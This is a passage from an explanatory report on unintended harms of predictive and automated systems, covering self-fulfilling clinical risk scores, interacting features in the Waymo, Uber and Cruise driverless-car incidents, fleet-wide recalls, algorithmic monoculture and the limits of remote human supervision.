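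The best data for such a model come from randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance. With ordinary records, researchers have to adjust for every reason that led doctors to treat some patients and not others, and they cannot test whether they have missed one. Sometimes the records also lack a comparison group. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, for example, the records cannot show what would have happened to them at home.

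Simply adding treatment to the model's inputs can make its predictions worse. Ansari, Baur and Admon point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) that because doctors treat sicker patients, an ordinary model often associates treatment with higher risk and so raises the predicted risk of people whom treatment has made safer.

Their own method separately estimates how much the treatment lowers risk and how much extra treatment the alerts caused. In the earlier example, the alerts led staff to treat 100 more patients, and treatment lowered their risk by an average of 30 percentage points. Adding those 30 points to the observed 10% gives the true figure of 40%. In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. Without correction, the measured share of alarms that were right was off by about 65% once treatment had become 16 percentage points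 more common. The method handles only one yes-or-no prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it would not suit a continually updated score such as Epic's.

### Withholding scores at random

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that hospitals calculate no score for a random sample of patients, called a holdout set, and train the next version of the model only on them. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model. The team's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Women with high scores take aspirin, which lowers their risk, so a model retrained on all women would underestimate the risk for similar women in future.

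The sample must be large enough to train a good model but no larger than necessary, because its members go without the score. If *N* is the number of patients and *n* the number held out, the total harm is

*harm per patient without a score × n + harm per patient with a score trained on n patients × (N − n).*

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 patients have a complication without a score, or 500 in total. A score is trained on a held-out group of these patients, who are treated without it. Training on 1,000 patients gives a score that cuts the complication rate among the rest to 4%, training on 2,000 cuts it to 3.5%, and training on 5,000 cuts it to 3.2%. Across all 10,000 patients, there are then 410 complications with 1,000 held out, 380 with 2,000 and 410 with 5,000.

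The ethical objection is that some patients are put at a disadvantage for the benefit of others. Caruana and colleagues say that randomising care to collect better data is usually unethical, and Ansari and colleagues worry about patients who go without a score once it is part of standard care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternative is a biased score for everyone. In their mathematical model, the excess harm from never updating the score, or from retraining it on all patients, grows in proportion to the population. With well-chosen holdout sets, the excess harm grows more slowly, about fourfold when the population grows eightfold. They accept that the method is unsuitable where leaving even one patient without a score would be intolerable.

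If a trial has found that the score saves lives, withholding it is hard to defend. If nobody has run such a trial, patients without a score may be no worse off, and they could be better off if the model is self-fulfilling. Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose testing whether the score helps by giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

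### Recording what followed each alert

In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking which patients a model's predictions have affected. A useful log would contain each score, whether anyone saw it and what staff did next. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such data help explain a fall in accuracy. Fewer bad outcomes than predicted may be a sign of success if clinicians usually follow the alerts, but if clinicians mostly ignore them, the model is probably overestimating risk.

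Logging costs less than a trial and withholds nothing from patients, so hospitals have little excuse for not doing it. But Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that even a complete log doesn't show how much the score influenced a decision, because the doctor might have treated the patient anyway. Hospitals could ask doctors to write down their plan before they see the score, though urgent cases may not leave time for this. Hospitals also can't simply retrain the model on patients who had a score but no treatment, since doctors probably judged those patients to be less ill, or too ill to benefit.

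*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which a log would make possible. This would slow the drift towards self-fulfilling predictions, but it would also make less use of data about the highest-risk patients, whose treatment the model affects most. The paper also points to patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction that they would do poorly. Their outcomes are valuable evidence that treatment can work, but doctors may have made exceptions for the fittest patients, so these cases could make treatment look more effective than it is.

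## Driving systems in which one feature defeats another

A diagnostic model usually produces one score, and a doctor decides what to do about it. An automated driving system (ADS) combines the outputs of many components to control the car itself. Interactions between components can therefore cause harm even when each component works as its engineers intended.

### How an ADS chooses a path

Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects. Uber's 2018 test cars had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One of these cars killed a pedestrian. According to the crash report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software tracked each object, calculated its speed and direction, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

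Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Uber's software generated several possible paths for each object, based on its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. In the robotaxis Cruise (2024) describes in a filing with a California regulator, a neural network made these predictions.

The planner chooses the car's path and speed. It starts with a route and changes the plan when another road user's predicted path crosses it. A perception error can therefore lead to a wrong prediction and then to a bad plan.

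The planner also has to handle conflicting rules. For example, a car behind a broken-down van may have to cross a solid line to make progress. One approach is to assign a penalty to each broken rule and choose the path with the lowest total. If crossing the line adds 5 and each minute of delay adds 2, the car will go round the van when the expected wait is more than two and a half minutes. Another approach is to rank the rules strictly, so that a lower rule never overrides a higher one. This makes the car easier to predict, but if obeying the solid line ranks above making progress, the car will stay behind the van until someone moves it.

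When breaking a rule carries a penalty, the car's decision depends on a prediction of how long the van will stay. A change to the prediction software can therefore change which rule the car breaks, even if the rules stay the same.

### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from its side, because children may be crossing. Waymo built its robotaxis to do this. It also gave them a feature to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses.

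On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The company described the resulting defect to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). While waiting for a school bus, a car would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way, even though the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

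For example, suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 10 to passing a school bus that is loading children and 15 to blocking a priority vehicle (both numbers are invented). If the prediction software estimates a 20% chance that the car is blocking the bus, waiting has an expected penalty of 3, so the car waits. If new software estimates an 80% chance, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 12, so the car passes the bus.

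The recall report gives the following chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it widely |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 traffic citations that it links to this behaviour |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
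| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent update |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall with NHTSA |

A safety recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a defect and its remedy. Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which it owned. The company had finished updating them more than three weeks before it filed the notice, and none had to go to a garage.

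NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a robotaxi that came out of a side street on 22 September and stopped beside a school bus. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA thought other cases were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

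At that rate, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between the wide deployment of the software and the end of the update, or about 1.5 million miles for each of the 12 citations. The behaviour must have been more common than that, since many cases would not have led to a citation, but a test drive of 100,000 miles would probably not have produced even one. Ordinary mileage is also a poor test of this feature because a car can drive many miles without meeting a school bus.

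Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour and said its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability probably made the behaviour less dangerous than it looks, but stopping for school buses is meant to protect children who appear too suddenly for a driver to avoid. Waymo's board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on a recall.

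After the remedy, Waymo's cars were no longer supposed to prioritize keeping out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus. In the example, the car would now wait regardless of the probability the prediction software calculated. This is more robust than correcting only the prediction, which a later update could change again. But because the rule has no exceptions, a car waiting for a school bus might hold up an ambulance behind it.

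### Whether the remedy worked

On 5 November, the day the update began, Waymo assured the school district in Austin, Texas, that software changes were in place. The district then sent NHTSA a letter, quoted in TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, that listed 19 incidents, five of them after the assurance. In one, a robotaxi passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo did not finish the update until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received it.

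The district asked Waymo to stop driving when buses were picking up and dropping off students. Waymo refused to suspend service in school districts because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By early January, the district's count had risen to 20, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

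Two more incidents followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the first, in which an empty robotaxi stopped for the bus but drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally. The defect covered by the recall apparently played no part, so Waymo may have removed one cause of its vehicles passing school buses while leaving others.

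To tell the causes apart, investigators need to know what the software predicted and planned at the time. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. NHTSA also asked for an explanation of each decision and every relevant design change since March 2020.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate. NHTSA reported in its notice that most of the incidents identified in the earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, by which date Waymo had finished the update. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

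The notice gives no counts, and a majority of incidents after the update does not prove that the update failed. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before the update and 15 in the six months after, most came after it even though the monthly rate halved. Schools may also have become more likely to report incidents once the problem was in the news. But every affected car was supposed to have the remedy by then, so either the remedy didn't work fully or the cars had other problems with school buses.

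Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. In November 2026, the company also issued two recalls over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

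### How Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, about 350 feet away, more than twice the distance the car needed to stop. This shortened version of the NTSB's table of what the software recorded shows why the car didn't stop.

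| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
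| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 centimetres in half a second, so two positions half a second apart show the person's direction. With only the latest position, the software could not distinguish a person crossing the road from one standing still.

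In Tempe, the software reclassified an object repeatedly and started a new track each time. Starting a new track makes some sense, because an object that no longer looks like a car may not be the one the software was following. A single reclassification also seems harmless, since a new track takes only a moment to build.

When the classification did stay the same for long enough, the software wrongly assumed that the woman would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, and predicted that she would pass safely to the left of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

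### The delay before emergency braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that the car was about to hit her, but a second feature, which Uber called "action suppression", delayed its response. Uber's design treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the human operator took over.

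The purpose was to stop the car from braking violently for hazards that did not exist, which is dangerous because the driver behind may not expect it. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these 25 followed a false alarm, but more sudden stops would probably have caused more rear-end collisions.

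In Tempe the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually. The operator had received no alert when the delay began and had been looking down until about a second before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

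Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because the design also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, braking within that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed only to about 35 mph, compared with about 18 mph if the car had braked at the full 7 metres per second squared from the same moment. The constant reclassification did more damage, because it had already used up more than four seconds.

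The Volvo that Uber had modified came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be optimistic.

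Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and then kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

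Uber also reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms. If so, the delay had given little protection against them, at least by then. But Uber had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so the result does not show what would have happened at the original speed.

### Moving off after a collision

The Cruise case began with a human driver's error. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi started braking only a quarter of a second before it hit her at about 18.6 mph. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash for Cruise, which published the analysis with its outside legal review. Exponent calculated that to avoid her, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which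 was about when she landed in its lane. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

The robotaxi stopped less than two seconds after hitting her. Cruise's software chose its next action by estimating how severe the collision was and which part of the car was hit. This collision called for an emergency stop, but the software classified it as a less serious side impact, for which the response was to pull over to the outermost lane and stop there. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor collision because a car stopped in the road can cause another crash.

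To locate the impact, the software used the positions of objects it had been tracking just before. The lidar sensors that supplied these positions had only one of the woman's legs in view, raised and bent towards the next lane, and the tracked position did not match her real one. The software classified the collision as a side impact.

Even so, the car did not need to move, since it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the car's position as an acceptable place to stop. The car set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping, dragging the woman about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph.

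This happened because the software was wrong about where the impact was, which helped determine the car's response. A failure to recognise her as a person was not the cause. As a precaution, Cruise had programmed the software to treat anything the car hit as a person unless it was a motor vehicle or other large object, and this worked.

While the car was dragging the woman, one of its rear wheels turned by a different amount from the others. A feature that monitored the car for faults detected the mismatch and immediately stopped it for good. The software never determined that a person was underneath. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

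Exponent relied on data from Cruise, which paid for the analysis, and the published version leaves out many technical details. But Exponent's finding that the car should not have moved was inconvenient for Cruise, which makes it easier to believe.

### Why tests of the parts can miss the problem

In each case, a reasonable feature relied on information or action that it didn't get. The table suggests tests that might have revealed this.

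| Feature | What it relied on | A test of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo: keep out of a priority vehicle's way | A correct prediction of what the bus will do | Replay recorded school-bus stops with each new version of the prediction software |
| Uber: wait a second before emergency braking | Early detection of the hazard, or an operator who reacts | Have a dummy with a bicycle cross between junctions while the operator does nothing |
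| Cruise: pull over after a side impact | The right point of impact and a correct map | Simulate hitting someone who is lying in front of the car, mostly out of the lidar's view |

Testing a component alone can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose developers test prediction software on 100,000 recorded encounters with other road users, of which 100 involve a stopped school bus. The old version gets 5% of all encounters wrong, including five with school buses. The new version gets 4% of ordinary encounters wrong but half of the school bus encounters. Total errors fall from 5,000 to about 4,050, so the developers release the new version, even though errors with school buses have risen from five to 50. The planner may respond to each of those 50 errors by driving past children.

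Testing every combination of features is impossible. A system with 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and each could behave differently at night, in rain or beside a school bus. Developers have to choose the most important combinations to test. It makes sense to start with features that can make the car move when another feature would keep it still, or that can delay braking, since these can turn a mistake in perception or prediction into an injury.

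Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Those trips must have shown that the system coped with normal traffic there, but they didn't reveal what would happen if somebody pushed a bicycle across the road at night while the operator was looking down. Developers can create such a situation deliberately in simulation or on a closed track, but only if somebody thinks of it.

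### Whether these are ordinary bugs

An experienced programmer might say that all three cases are ordinary bugs that need no special category. Program features interfered with one another long before machine learning. Cruise's map contained a plain mistake. Uber's engineers could easily have predicted that people would cross outside crosswalks, and the NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed the risks from its system's limitations. Waymo identified its problem within weeks and corrected the software, as any company would with a bug.

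Calling these harms unintended should not excuse the companies, but much of the software involved was not buggy in the usual sense, because it met its specification. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and its one-second delay worked as designed.

The answer changes if the specification covers the whole car. Any reasonable specification would require the car to wait for a school bus and to stay still when someone is underneath it. By that standard, the Waymo and Cruise cars malfunctioned, even though many of their parts did what they were supposed to do. Developers therefore need requirements for the whole vehicle's behaviour as well as for each component, and they need to retest against them after every update, including updates that seem unrelated to school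 buses or collisions.

Fewer features would not necessarily make cars safer. Volvo's emergency braking would probably have saved the woman in Tempe if it had been on, and Cruise's wheel monitoring ended the dragging in San Francisco. Both used different information than the software that had gone wrong. Volvo's system had its own sensors, and Cruise's monitor used wheel speeds rather than the tracked position of the pedestrian. A backup that relied on the same incorrect position would probably have let the Cruise car keep going.

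## Road situations nobody specified, and errors shared by a whole fleet

A driverless car will meet some situations that no engineer described. If it handles one of these badly, every other car running the same software is likely to do the same.

### Why a list of rare situations is never complete

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual road situation, such as a mattress in the fast lane or a horse at a junction, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. The car will then meet an unusual situation about every 1,000 miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, will meet about 2,000 a week.

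A developer who test-drives a million miles will record about 1,000 unusual situations, but some will repeat, so they will cover only about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. About nine in ten of the unusual situations that follow will be of a kind the developer has never recorded. Even after 10 million miles, more than a third of the kinds will still be unrecorded.

In reality some situations are far rarer than others, so the last entries take even longer to find. Developers can estimate how often new situations will appear from the share of recorded ones that have come up only once, a method called the Good–Turing estimate. If 400 of 1,000 recorded situations are the only ones of their kind, roughly 40% of the next ones will be new. The length of the list also depends on how finely the situations are divided. "Closed ramp" could be split by whether the sign has fallen over, whether it is dark, and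 whether the road crew has moved half the cones. Twenty such yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations.

Engineers therefore rely on general rules and on models that generalise from recorded drives. Both sometimes give the wrong answer in situations nobody anticipated.

### A flooded road and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives the location as San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Slowing is a good response to a large puddle, and stopping on a fast road has its own dangers. But here the software detected the hazard and responded wrongly, because a car that enters deep water can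 go out of control.

Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It decided on a recall four days later and was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over how its cars respond to police officers or other emergency staff directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo's software apparently did not keep following the officer's instructions while the view was blocked, as a human driver normally would. The company had updated every car by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

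### Freeway closures that the cars drove into

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six incidents the following April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. One happened in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more followed on 19 April. Road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so the cars could in principle have had them on their maps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.

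On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had ranked avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of the zone, or both. A car with the ranking problem might, for example, steer through a gap in the cones to get away from a truck drifting towards it. Better recognition of cones would not fix this problem, which resembles the one behind the school-bus recall.

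Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo installed it between 16 and 29 June, and public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

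The incursions also resumed. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a robotaxi tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing all traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

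California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV blamed "recurring incursions" that had continued despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The ban covers both passenger service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed a second recall over closures. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

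Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn ones. But 11 incursions without a collision are compatible with a true collision risk as high as about one in four per incursion, and a construction crew on foot does not expect traffic inside the cones. The June remedy was clearly incomplete, and whether it achieved anything is harder to say. Waymo described 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, but without knowing how many closures its cars passed in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate fell.

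The four recalls cover different numbers of vehicles, partly because the fleet was growing. At least one press report gave 3,871 for the November recalls, apparently repeating the June figure. The November numbers below come from Rivers's account of the recall documents, and the others come from Waymo's filings.

| Recall in 2026 | Vehicles | Which vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes (26E026) | 3,791 | All driverless cars | Restrictions from 20 April; final remedy pending in May |
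| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | 3,871 | Cars capable of driverless freeway trips | Software update by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | Apparently the whole fleet | No freeway driving; final remedy pending |
| Manual traffic control | 4,488 | Apparently the whole fleet | Software update by 6 November |

### One mistake in many cars

The incursions came in clusters. If Waymo's count of eight incidents up to 6 November includes the three Burlingame cars, 18 of the 24 incursions described above happened on four days.

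Suppose 100 human drivers pass a badly marked closure, and each has a 1% chance of driving into it. On average one will do so, and if they err independently, the chance that seven or more will is less than one in 10,000. Now suppose a fleet's software misreads one closure in 100. The average error rate is the same, but all the errors happen at that one closure, where every car may drive in. A safety team could see months without an error and then have seven cars drive into a closure in one day.

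Human drivers can make the same mistake, as when a confusing sign misleads many of them or they follow the car in front. But they differ in eyesight, caution and experience, so some will usually notice the problem. Copies of the same software differ only in what their sensors pick up.

Errors that cluster in time do more harm than the same number spread out when the cars compete for something limited, such as road space or the attention of remote staff. But if each incursion carries the same risk of hitting a worker, seven in one day are as dangerous as seven spread over a year.

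### A cautious rule in a power failure

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reports that robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as American drivers are supposed to. In some cases it also requests confirmation from a person at the company that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power failures. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

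A queue of this kind can grow very quickly. Suppose ten remote assistants together answer 20 requests a minute. If ten requests arrive each minute, a car waits about half a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest faces a delay of ten minutes. The cars follow the same rule in both cases, and an engineer who tested it on one car at one dark traffic light would have found nothing wrong.

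Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. He speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. He considers the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He has argued that a system that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help, in a way a human driver would not, may belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4.

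Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the number of dark traffic lights, and points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. That explanation is probably fair, but the company did not say how many cars got stuck or for how long. It eventually suspended service and had the cars pull over.

Its remedy was to give every car information about regional power failures so that it could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Dark signals are less ambiguous when a car has data showing that the whole district has lost power, so it sends fewer requests for confirmation. That also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

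### When many institutions use one model

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse in ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

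Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three candidates, two good and one poor, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm has its own recruiter, who ranks a good candidate first 80% of the time, is equally likely to favor either good candidate, and orders the other two at random. An algorithm available to both firms works the same way but ranks a good candidate first 90% of the time. If both firms use their own recruiters, they make a total of 1.48 good hires on average. If both use the algorithm, they make only 1.45, because its first choice is already taken when the second firm chooses, and that firm has to rely on the random ordering of the other two. Its own recruiter's first choice would often still have been available. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to give it up.

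This result depends on firms competing for the same people, so it does not carry over directly to hospitals or cars. But hospitals or cars that use the same model can make the same errors. If three hospitals use unrelated models that each miss 10% of tumours, and the errors are independent, all three will miss one tumour in 1,000, so a patient who seeks a second and third opinion is fairly safe. If all three use the same model and see the same scan, they will all miss the same 10% of tumours.

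In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this "outcome homogenization". They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the hospital example, the ratio is 100. In their experiments, models trained on the same data usually had a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples. Building models on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, lowering the ratio in the image tests.

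Products from competing companies also fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems on 11 datasets. On one set of spoken digits, three speech recognisers had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. Improvements to a system rarely fixed such cases, which made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but only about 10% of those it did correct.

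Some of this overlap may mean that certain cases are hard for everyone, since people also share errors. When Toups and colleagues compared models with dermatologists on images of skin disease, the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. But unlike the dermatologists, the models agreed with one another more on darker skin, whether they were right or wrong.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about four million applications to 156 employers, all of which used one company's software to screen applicants. Among people who applied for ten jobs, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. But in an earlier study of 83,000 applications to large US firms, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions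 would produce. Bommasani's team also ran every applicant through every model and found that each person would have passed at least one, though an unlucky applicant might have to apply very widely to find it.

There are good objections to treating this as a disaster. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that the overall loss is limited in one model of a hiring market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that once a firm has hired its favourite, the next firm chooses from a smaller pool, so rejection by one need not mean rejection by all. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm may change who goes without a job but not how many people do. That argument is much weaker in medicine and driving, because missing one patient's tumour does not free up a correct diagnosis for another, and a car that enters a construction zone does not keep another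 car out.

### One correction for every car

Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo changed where its whole fleet could drive, and it installed the June update on all the affected cars in two weeks. No government could change a habit in thousands of human drivers that fast, and what one driver learns from a near miss doesn't automatically reach other drivers.

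Working out what an update should contain takes much longer than installing it. After the Bay Area incursions of 18 May, Waymo needed four weeks before it could begin the June update. That update did not prevent the incursions of October and November, and the measures that followed the Phoenix incidents had not prevented those of 18 May. Similarly, most of the violations that regulators identified in the school-bus case came after Waymo had finished installing the update. Each correction reached every car but did not cover every way the error could arise.

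A software update can spread a defect through a fleet as easily as a fix, and the school-bus defect arrived in a routine release. Restricting where the cars may drive is safer than updating their software because it works even if nobody understands the cause, but the company cannot offer service in the restricted places until the restriction ends. By late November 2026, Waymo still had no final remedy for closed freeway lanes, and its driverless cars were staying off all freeways.

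## What human supervisors catch and miss

A company can correct its software only after an error is discovered, whereas a person who checks each decision is supposed to catch the error before it does harm. This check does not guarantee that a system is safe, though many people assume it does. It works only if the person notices the problem, has the information to judge it, has enough time, is willing to disagree with the machine and can still change what happens. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59% of the time.

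### The remote assistant in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

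The software had stopped the car correctly, and the human check reversed that decision. The assistant clearly had the power to change what happened, since a one-word answer set the car moving. The NTSB's account does not include what the assistant could see or how long they looked. The prompt may have contributed because it combines two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

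Human drivers at the scene did no better. Four passed the bus before the assistant answered, and a fifth followed the robotaxi past it.

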